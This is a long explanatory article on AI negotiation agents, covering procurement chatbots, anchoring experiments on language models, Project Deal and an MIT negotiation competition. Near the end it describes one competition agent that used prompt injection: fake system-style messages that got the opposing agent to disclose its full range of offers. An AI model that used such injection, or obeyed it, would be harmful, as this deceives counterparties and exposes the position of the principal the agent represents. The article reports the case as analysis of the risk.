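Suppose this supplier sells the company $100,000 of goods a year and borrows at 12%. If it waits another 45 days for payment, the company will owe it about $12,300 more at any time, which will cost the supplier about $1,480 a year in interest. If the company can borrow at 5%, the delay saves it only about $620 a year. Both would be better off with the old payment date and a 1% discount, which would cost the supplier and save the company $1,000 a year. They will reach that deal only if the chatbot's menu includes it, or if the supplier proposes it and the chatbot can accept it.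 Otherwise, the supplier should accept payment in 75 days only if the invitation to bid is worth at least $1,480 a year.

The supplier also doesn't know the chatbot's limits. In another of Pactum's illustrations, the chatbot asks for a year-end discount of 2%, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the chatbot agrees because 1.5% is within the buyer's range. The supplier can't tell whether 1% would have been enough.

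A choice from a menu can also reveal information about the person or company making it. In *The Negotiation Trap*, Engel had the language model GPT-4o play a customer and found that a supplier always earned more by offering a choice of contract terms than by offering everyone the same terms. The choice showed which customers would pay extra for protective terms and could hint at who would pay more for the product itself. The extra profit was larger when the least protective terms were called the default and better ones an "upgrade". People may not choose as GPT-4o did, and at Walmart the buyer writes the menu. But a supplier that agrees to wait 75 days for payment in return for more chances to bid still reveals that it can wait for its money and wants more business.

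Suppliers can refuse, and about a third of Walmart's did not reach a deal. In the agenda-setter model, the proposer's power depends on how bad the fallback is for the other side. A supplier's fallback is normally the existing contract, which is much better than closed schools. However, the company influences that fallback, because it can buy elsewhere once the contract runs out. Pactum's customers can also restart talks with a single click after a supplier declines, so a refusal may only postpone the decision.

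The preset limits work as a commitment, since pleading won't move the chatbot past them. But Pactum passes anything outside the limits to the company's own staff, so a supplier with an unusual proposal may do well to make it anyway. It could reach someone who can change the agenda.

### Competitive and collaborative chatbots

The company also decides how hard its chatbot bargains. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects negotiations in three experiments, two in a laboratory with business students and one online with professional negotiators. The participants played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer and took either a competitive or a collaborative approach.

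The competitive chatbot got larger discounts and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and it finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again. Those who faced the competitive chatbot tended to use insistent and intimidating language in return. They still got worse terms, though they might have done even worse by staying polite.

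Herold and colleagues also compared non-critical items with bottleneck items, which a buyer needs and can't easily get from anyone else. Selling a bottleneck item should put a supplier in a stronger position, but the type of item made no significant difference. Herold and colleagues think this indicates that chatbots can be effective in a variety of settings. It may also mean that people with a strong position fail to use it against a chatbot, or that the experiments were too small to detect a difference.

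Every buyer in these experiments was a chatbot, so the results show the effect of the chatbot's approach but not how a human buyer would have done. They suggest that a company has the most reason to use the competitive version on suppliers whose goodwill it doesn't need, and small suppliers are more likely to be among them.

### Bargaining without words

People don't always do worse against a model than against another person. Fu and colleagues summarize *Haggling with a bot*, an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. Most results were similar to those between people, so the retailers generally did better than the business students who got about 40% of the surplus against GPT-5. The exception came when retailers bore the inventory risk (they had to pay for stock they might not sell)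 and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The model suppliers then got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

A simple example suggests why this combination could hurt the retailer. A supplier makes calendars for $2 each, and a shop sells them for $10. The shop is equally likely to sell 50 or 100, and unsold calendars are worthless. If the shop orders 100 at $6 each, the supplier makes $400 for certain. The shop makes $400 if it sells them all and loses $100 if it sells only 50, for an average of $150. The price still looks fair because it is halfway between $2 and $10, which seems to give each side $4 per calendar.

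At that order size, a price of $4.75 would give each side $275 on average. In a conversation, the shop owner can explain that she may have to throw half the calendars away. If she can send only a number, an offer of $4.75 looks like ordinary haggling, and splitting the difference with a supplier who asked for more leaves her with less than half the surplus. She also has to do the calculation herself, which is easy for a capable model but hard for most people during a negotiation.

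A form with boxes only for price and quantity can also exclude a better deal, such as one with a refund clause. Suppose the supplier agreed to refund the full $6 for each unsold calendar. The shop would then make $300 on average and the supplier $250, so the price that looked fair would be close to fair.

People in Osaka did reasonably well with numbers alone, but the equal split there was obvious. Being limited to numbers probably hurts negotiators most when the fair number is hard to work out.

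Words may also help if people can talk a model into concessions. The evidence on how models react to the format is indirect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts, and the main patterns persisted when the models could send only structured offers. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that models anchored at extreme values both in free text and with numbers alone. If the format changes the models' behavior so little, the loss in Chen and Huang's experiment may come mainly from how the format limits the person.

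Companies have reason to prefer forms because software can check a completed form more easily than a conversation. A company that chooses forms for convenience could unintentionally weaken its suppliers' position.

### When an algorithm names the price

Retailers also use software to bargain with customers. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, and a language model that bargains with buyers on behalf of sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

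*Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations involving consumers and businesses. People made counteroffers closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. Participants believed the algorithm was more precise and had more information about the market. Suppose a shop asks $500 for a sofa. A customer who would have countered a salesperson with $400 might counter an algorithm with $440. If the two sides then meet halfway, the customer pays $470 instead of $450.

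The customer seems to stay closer to the anchor because he takes it as information about what the sofa is worth. If people were merely adjusting too little, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to be stronger with an algorithm. Casting doubt on the AI's infallibility also weakened the effect, as one would expect if belief in the number was causing it.

The belief is partly reasonable, because a company's chatbot often does have better data than the person it is bargaining with. Walmart's tool uses historical information to calculate what it should pay. But a negotiator who knows the market price doesn't have to offer it. The same data can help a company judge how far from that price it can open without losing the deal. De Haan and Linde's sellers failed to give less weight to numbers that their opponents had chosen, and people are probably even less likely to do so when the opponent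 has a reputation for accuracy.

An AI may therefore be able to anchor people more easily than a human could, even if it is no better at bargaining. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, who can often least afford to overpay. Shen and Jin's participants responded to described scenarios, so the effect could be smaller when people spend their own money. It is also likely to be smaller when they have other price data, like the data that helped car buyers and hospitals.

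The Osaka participants, by contrast, offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered people. The two results are compatible because the Osaka participants had no reason to treat the AI's offers as expert advice, since there was no market price that the AI might know better than they did.

### Whether suppliers are better off

A supplier that once had to accept standard terms can now negotiate. If it can refuse without penalty and judges the offers correctly, negotiating can't leave it worse off. The software also makes offers easier to judge because suppliers can consider them at their own pace, which they told Walmart made them feel less pushed into a quick decision. Someone who is slow at working out what 45 days of extra credit costs can take an afternoon to do it. The talks still finish sooner than before, in days instead of weeks.

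Suppliers also seem to like the system. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human, and Pactum puts the figure at 82% for one Walmart campaign on payment terms. People who only imagine such a negotiation are more skeptical. In a study by Sondern and colleagues, cited by Fu and colleagues, participants expected less trust and a less satisfying experience from negotiating a job with an AI. Suppliers who have used the chatbot know more about it, but the surveys probably leave out those who ignored its messages. Pactum reports that 37% of the suppliers it contacts never start a negotiation.

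A supplier's preference for the chatbot doesn't show that it got a good deal. Some suppliers had been better off when the buyer paid little attention to their terms. Pactum describes a company whose policy is to pay after 90 days but which actually pays after anywhere from 0 to 180. A payment campaign is meant to end this inconsistency, so a supplier that was being paid in 30 days could lose from it, while one that waited 180 days could gain.

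The balance may also shift toward the company over time. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's AI got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier. The supplier also learns about the AI, but only from its own deals, whereas a company can compare thousands. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business school case on Walmart and Maersk, mentions the difficulty of maintaining supplier relationships and leaving enough room for personal contact.

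A company can give suppliers more say over the agenda without negotiating every clause by hand. *Friend or foe* (Cummins and Jensen, 2024) describes an approach at the oil company BP that gives suppliers a sense of control over the contract terms and an incentive to focus only on the items that really matter to them. BP also looks for patterns over time and considers changing its standard terms in response. Under such a system, a supplier that cares most about how much notice it gets before a contract ends could raise that point, even if the buyer had been thinking only about discounts and payment dates.

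## How opening offers move language models

A supplier that can't change the options a chatbot offers can still propose its own number. Opening numbers influence people even when they are random, and *The Illusion of Rationality* found that when leading AI models negotiated with each other, final prices were also near the opening proposal. In both people and models, the cause could be bias, treating the number as evidence, or splitting the difference. Most of the evidence comes from models bargaining with other models, because researchers can run thousands of these negotiations cheaply.

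### Sellers told to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over 161 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist, including a $15 stool and an apartment. Buyer and seller each had a target price, and the same model played both roles. In a second version, the researchers also instructed the seller to start above its target, without giving it a figure. In a third, they warned the buyer that the seller would do this. Each model played each version 322 times. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 100 is the seller's, the average prices were:

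| Model | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

The instruction raised prices by roughly 26 to 44 points, and in every model at least half of the increase remained after the warning. This looks more like bias than inference. A buyer that knows a high opening is a tactic can learn little from it about the seller's real limit, so a buyer that had treated the opening only as evidence should have gone most of the way back to the original price.

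However, the instruction may have changed more than the opening offer. In one negotiation over the apartment, GPT-4o as seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300. Raising the opening can hardly raise the final price by a larger amount, so the seller probably also bargained harder afterwards, unless the difference was chance.

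Paying more did not make the buyers noticeably less satisfied. After each negotiation, the models answered a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. Takenami and colleagues read 50 GPT-4o cases closely. In 32 of them, the buyer paid more when the seller had opened high, yet reported more satisfaction. They suggest that the buyer counted the seller's concession as a success. People's satisfaction with a negotiation does not always match their results either.

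The researchers then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model, either OpenAI's o1 or Alibaba's QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. Both buyers in each pair faced the same seller.

| Buyer | Price increase when the seller opened high | Same, with the buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 22 points |
| o1 | 28 points | 14 points |
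| Qwen2.5 | 29 points | 14 points |
| QwQ | 18 points | 0 points |

The evidence is mixed for Takenami and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning reduces anchoring. Without a warning, o1 lost as much to anchoring as GPT-4o, though it paid less in every version. The warning helped o1 more than GPT-4o and protected QwQ completely. Reasoning seems to have helped these models mainly to act on a warning, which a company can add to its agent's instructions for free.

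### A $30 difference in the asking price

To measure the effect of an opening offer's amount, researchers have to set that amount themselves. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) did this in one part of AgoraBench, its set of bargaining tests. Three Google models tried to buy a camera from a seller that opened at either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer.

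| Buyer | Seller asks $550 | Seller asks $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller asked for $30 less, the three models paid an average of $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40 less. Oh and colleagues call this anchoring, which is right in a loose sense, but these savings could occur without any effect on the buyer's judgment. A buyer that always made the same counteroffer, whatever the asking price, and then met the seller halfway would save $15, and none of the models saved more than that.

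Making the first offer helped two of the buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it opened than when the seller did. Some models also undermine their own first offers. In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered $480, then $475, then $450, and finally agreed to $480. People normally move their offers towards the other side's, and a seller who sees a buyer go back and forth learns not to take its offers seriously.

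Models can also treat offers as evidence of the other side's position. Oh and colleagues gave buyers guidance based on measures such as the buyer's share of the surplus. With this guidance, Gemini 1.5 Pro began to estimate the seller's cost, and it concluded from one concession that the cost was "probably closer to $400". Buyers with the guidance did better on average than those with an ordinary prompt, on a score that combines price with getting the right product. A buyer that reasons this way will still respond to an opening offer, but how it responds depends on what it infers from the offer.

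### What a correlation can hide

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that both averages are equally likely. At these prices, the best order is the average demand. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in all.

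The correlation between the opening quantity and the final quantity was 0.911 when the buyer opened but only 0.164 when the seller did, where 1 means that the two move in perfect step. These figures seem to suggest that an opening offer anchors the other side strongly when the buyer makes it but hardly at all when the seller does.

Yet the same pattern can appear without anchoring, because shops know the demand and suppliers don't. Suppose every shop ends up with exactly the quantity it needs, whatever the opening offer. If shops make that offer, those that need 80 propose 80 and those that need 40 propose 40, so the correlation between opening and final quantities is 1. If suppliers make it, they all propose about 60, and the correlation is close to zero.

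The models behaved much like this. Buyers opened at 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, while sellers opened at 60.5. The final quantities averaged 74.3 and 41.0, respectively. Most of the difference between buyers and sellers disappeared once Liang and Xu separated the two levels of demand.

| Correlation between opening and final terms | Quantity, buyer opens | Quantity, seller opens | Payment, buyer opens | Payment, seller opens |
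|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negotiations | 0.911 | 0.164 | 0.862 | 0.381 |
| High demand only | 0.349 | 0.435 | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Low demand only | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.628 | 0.478 |

Even the remaining correlations may not come from anchoring. Each row combines nine models, and a model that miscalculates the best order may both propose the wrong quantity and accept it from its copy. The rows also combine patient and impatient sellers. A patient seller can ask for a higher payment and get one even if its opening offer didn't influence the buyer.

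Who made the first offer mattered little. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when sellers did. This 1.3-point difference is smaller than the roughly 4 points theory predicts, even though both sides were told that the proposer gets the larger share. People in Osaka gained far more from going first against GPT-5.4, but there the first player also lost less from delay and made the last offer.

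A buyer with high demand takes a risk by opening with the true quantity, because the seller learns how much there is to gain. When buyers opened, those with high demand paid an average of $42.89 a unit and those with low demand paid $40.32. When sellers opened, the two groups paid about the same, $41.80 and $42.27. The sellers therefore seem to have made some use of what a buyer's opening revealed.

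### Patience written into the prompt

The split depended much more on patience. Liang and Xu told both agents what fraction of its gains each side would keep after every refused offer.

| Buyer keeps | Seller keeps | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The models mostly moved in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split than the theory predicts. Making the buyer slightly less patient, at 0.7 instead of 0.9, should have halved its share but had almost no effect. The researchers' design explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

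A company can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions. Models exchange offers in seconds, so the company's actual loss from each round of talks can be much smaller than the prompt states. When sellers actually kept 0.7 of their gains after each delay, seven of the nine models earned more for them if the prompt gave the figure as 0.9. For buyers who actually kept 0.9, five of the nine did better with a lower figure. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, about $278 per negotiation, but the researchers picked the best of three settings afterwards, so such gains look larger than a company could count on.

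In these tests, the other agent received the same figure and had no reason to doubt it. In a real sale, a desperate seller can tell her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry, but the buyer's agent may not believe that she can wait. She can at least leave her deadline out of any information her own agent might repeat.

Skill also affected how the two sides split the profit. GPT-5.2 made $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $251 less, or $680, when it sold to GPT-5.2. The combined profit was about $1,500 either way, so GPT-5.2 gained almost entirely at the other model's expense. Each side opened equally often, so moving first can't explain the difference. Negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was selling, which suggests that it held out for more.

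An ambitious opening may have helped Gemini 3 Pro, which typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. Against itself it got about half, since both sides opened this way. As a buyer facing GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it got 66.7%. But it also conceded less when the seller was in a hurry, so the opening alone doesn't explain that result.

### High openings from strong and weak sellers

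An ambitious opening is a sign of good alternatives only if negotiators with poor ones open less ambitiously. Shah and colleagues tested this with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In an earlier study with the same limits, people started and settled close to $230,000. The models acting as buyers started at $225,000, and their median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

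The researchers then gave one or both sides a strong or weak position. A strong seller had plenty of interest and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell at any cost in a recession. A weak buyer had new children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. These details mostly didn't change how the models bargained, and weak sellers still opened near the top of the range. With o4-mini on both sides, the median price was $226,300 for strong sellers and $235,000 for weak ones.

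The prompts may explain part of this. They gave buyers a target of $225,000, so a buyer that opened there may just have been following instructions. They also left both limits unchanged, so the seller in a recession had a reason to hurry but still couldn't accept less than $225,000. The models were also small. Liang and Xu's models did respond to a weak position when it was expressed as a number in a formula, and a story about a recession may be harder to turn into a price.

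Some facts did affect the prices the models agreed to. Without details of the house or nearby sales, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six combinations of strong and weak positions. With those details, including sale prices from $213,300 to $239,600, it settled between $230,000 and $233,800. Comparable sales are good evidence of a house's value, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model used them as evidence or merely moved towards some higher numbers.

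High openings can be very profitable for stronger models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models bought from and sold to one another. The seller always named the first price. OpenAI's o3 asked for 3.04 times its minimum on average, while the others asked for about twice theirs. As a seller, o3 got 77.0% of the surplus, the most of any model, and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides.

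o3 managed this by lowering its price quickly, giving up about 55% of its remaining margin above its minimum in each round. If its minimum is $100, it opens at $304, then asks for $192 and then $141. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 72.6% of the surplus and closed slightly fewer deals (91.7%). It opened at only about twice its minimum and gave up 43% of its remaining margin per round, so on the same item it would ask for about $205, then $160 and then $134. After two concessions, the two sellers' prices are almost the same.

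All five models had received advice to open aggressively, and o3 took it furthest. Buyers could look up past prices for each item, which should have limited the effect of high openings, but that was not enough for some. Against o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6% of the surplus as a buyer. Even o3, the strongest buyer, kept only 32.3% when it bought from itself. The seller's role alone doesn't explain o3's advantage, because DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly when it played against itself. But with only five models, the effect of o3's high openings is hard to separate from the effect of its other skills.

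A developer can also train a model to bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on transcripts of a stronger model negotiating with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they reached fewer deals. Further training through practice against GPT-4.1 restored the lost deals but reduced their share somewhat. The researchers attribute the reduction to that training's scoring, which didn't distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one.

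### When a person gets the offer

Suppose the house buyer faces an AI agent that opens at 480. If a human seller had opened at that price, he might reasonably have raised his estimate of her alternatives. He has less reason to do so here, because the agent may have opened at 480 whatever the seller's alternatives were. Nearby sales are a better guide, and he should decide on a counteroffer before he sees the agent's number. People may find this hard, since they tend to stay closer to an offer when an algorithm makes it.

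He should also expect the first concession to look generous. A seller like o3 that drops from $304 to $192 has cut its price by more than a third but is still asking nearly twice its minimum. Someone who measures success by how far the agent came down will be pleased with a poor deal, much like the GPT-4o buyers.

A written limit also helps against pressure. Bergemann and colleagues tested each pair of models on 600 cases. In 200 of them, no price suited both sides, so any deal was a mistake for at least one side. GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases when o3 was buying, while o3 never did so against itself. A person has instructions to check before agreeing only if he has written them down.

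A person who makes the opening offer will probably get a better price from many of these models if he names an ambitious number, though he can't know how the company has prepared its agent. If the agent is prepared for the tactic and reasons well, the number may have no effect, and an extremely high or low offer could still lose him the deal.

### Telling bias from inference

To find out why a model responds to an opening offer, researchers would have to choose the offer at random and tell the model they had done so. Suppose an AI buyer is bargaining for the house against a simple program that plays the seller. The program opens at 380 or 480 depending on a coin toss, then makes the same later offers either way. The researchers tell half the buyers about the coin toss and let the others assume the seller chose the price. Before each buyer replies, they privately ask it to estimate the lowest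 price the seller would take.

A buyer that knows a coin toss set the opening offer can learn nothing from it. If its estimate is still higher after an opening of 480 than after one of 380, it is biased. If the estimate rises by 10 among these buyers and by 30 among buyers that don't know about the toss, about 10 of the 30 would be bias and the other 20 would be inference.

The buyer's private estimate matters because its counteroffers can hide the effect of anchoring. A buyer that expects to meet halfway has a reason to answer a higher opening with a lower counteroffer, to bring the midpoint back down. Judged by its offers alone, it might seem unaffected by the opening, or moved in the opposite direction, even though its estimate of the seller's limit has risen. The seller's later offers are fixed so that it can't bargain harder after a high opening, as may have happened in the experiment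 by Takenami and colleagues.

De Haan and Linde did something similar with people, comparing random numbers with numbers an opponent had chosen. Among the studies of models, Oh and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirement, because they set the asking price themselves. But they did not tell the buyer that the price carried no information, so a sensible buyer could still have inferred something from it, rightly or wrongly. Takenami and colleagues come closest to meeting the second, because they warned some buyers about the tactic, but they let the sellers pick their own numbers. In the other experiments, the models' openings depended on what they knew and how they bargained, so the effect of the opening itself is hard to isolate.

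The leading models of late 2026 have already surpassed the newest ones in these five studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The comparisons that changed only the opening price or the seller's instructions used much older models, such as Gemini 1.5 and o1. Later models may well be less biased, just as QwQ was less biased than Qwen2.5.

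## Weaker AI agents against stronger ones, and people who use AI help

The models in those experiments bargained over hypothetical contracts and cameras. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of its employees. It gave some employees a weaker model than others, without telling them.

### An office market with two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in San Francisco each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone, and one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

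Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees learned which market was real only after rating the results of all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

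Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item under different agents. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05 (the median was $12). In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku.

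These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the agents sold.

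In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus users may have won some of those deals over Haiku users who wanted the same items.

The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce.

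With only 28 people, the comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The employees also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and getting a wanted bike may matter more than saving $2.45 on it. But they could see the results of all four markets side by side. A customer who sees only the price their own agent agreed to has even less chance of noticing a loss.

### Aggressive instructions and asking prices

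Some employees wanted a friendly agent, while others wanted a tough one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item sold, but the asking prices they gave in their interviews were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive instructions also didn't significantly change how likely an item was to sell.

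High openings may still work on AI agents. The asking price is itself the anchor, so if high asking prices pulled up final prices, aggressive sellers would earn more because they asked for more. Their advantage would then disappear in a comparison of sellers with similar asking prices, which is roughly what happened.

The results don't show that anchoring worked, either, because the sellers chose their own asking prices. As with opening offers on eBay, the item's quality may explain both the asking price and the sale price, since someone with a better snowboard asks for more and gets more.

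Opus may have been the better seller partly because it opened with a higher price. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. But the competing bids would have helped Opus at any opening price.

Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a saving of about $3, more than Opus saved its buyers. Anthropic's remark that the model mattered much more than the instructions is therefore uncertain. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

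### Why a weak seller lost more than a weak buyer

In Anthropic's market, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount by having the weaker model. In the simulations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), sellers had much more to lose than buyers. Nine models bargained over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer always made the first offer. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as the strong agent and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

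| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

A 14% lower price can cost a seller nearly all of its profit. Suppose a dealer pays $8,000 for a car that two strong agents would trade for $9,400. With the weakest agent, the dealer would get about $8,070, and its profit would fall from $1,400 to about $70.

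The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the wider comparison. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

The retail price may explain the difference. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below it, so a buyer with a weak agent could hardly lose more than that unless the agent paid above retail. A seller with a weak agent could lose its whole profit margin. The used goods in Anthropic's market had no published retail price to limit buyers' losses.

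Some weak buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was 20% above it. Many revealed the budget when the seller asked, although their instructions were to reveal it only if necessary. The sellers then based their offers on that number, and the buyers accepted. A generous budget also made buyers less persistent, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

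A person can therefore help a weak agent by telling it less. The house buyer, who would pay up to 500, could give his agent a limit of 430 and have it ask him before going higher. He would be safer if payment software also enforced the limit, because weak models don't always stay within a limit set only in their instructions. The small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.7% for o3.

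These are old models, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is larger than most people would face if they used a current model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that a more capable buyer won't necessarily get more for its owner, because capable models tend towards balanced deals. But the evidence for this comes from models bargaining with copies of themselves, and GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini when the two bargained with each other.

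Models can also fail to use an advantage in information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained over cheap goods. When only the seller was informed, the buyer got substantially more than half the surplus, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The buyer's lead was larger with Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides than with the small Qwen3.5-9B, so more capability didn't solve the problem. This advantage for buyers may not last, since a company that loses money this way has good reason to change its agent's instructions.

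### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Instructions mattered a great deal in a negotiation competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries designed agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents all ran on the same model, so participants competed through their prompts. The three scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

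Warm agents, which were told to be friendly and empathetic, reached more deals. Dominant agents, which pushed assertively for their own interests, claimed more of the value when they made a deal but created less value jointly with the other side. The most aggressive agents were also more likely to end up with no deal. One called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim any value.

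Warmth and dominance can also work together. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it had learned to get as much value as possible. It was good at reaching deals and claiming value. The evidence is only correlational, though, because the participants wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have been better negotiators in other ways.

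MIT professor Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. A weak party therefore can't rely on a ruthless counterpart to lose the deal by treating it badly. It still makes sense for the weak party to be warm, since it has the most to lose if the talks fail.

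The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. People know they should prepare this way, but they can't do it thoroughly almost 400 times in a row. Another successful agent used prompt injection. In messages that looked like system instructions, it told the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that its counterpart wouldn't see the answers.

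A person would probably see through such a message, but an unprotected AI agent may not, and it could reveal how weak its side is. Keeping that hidden is what helps a weak party most, which is another reason to leave the true limit out of the agent's instructions.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

All these agents bargained in place of people. To find out whether people do better with AI help, researchers first needed to know how people and AI systems each perform alone. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three players trade colored chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. The value of other chips varied by player, from 10 cents to $1, and players knew only their own values. Each player could propose three trades, which the other two could accept or refuse.

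The 216 human players tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but can rule out good trades. For example, one player might value blue chips at 60 cents and another at 90, while both value green chips at 50. The first player won't swap one blue chip for one green, since she would lose 10 cents. But if she trades two blue chips for three green ones, she gives up $1.20 in value and gets $1.50, while he gives up $1.50 and gets $1.80. Both gain 30 cents.

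Language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, and other models usually accepted. The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that updated its estimates of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal. It asked for more chips than it gave, and its offers were often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents reached 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o. People never played against the Bayesian agents, and might have refused their offers even more often.

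Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, then gave 243 people help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of game. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help. An adviser suggested a move before the player acted, a coach commented on the player's own draft, and a delegate moved for the player without asking for approval. Players chose each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had.

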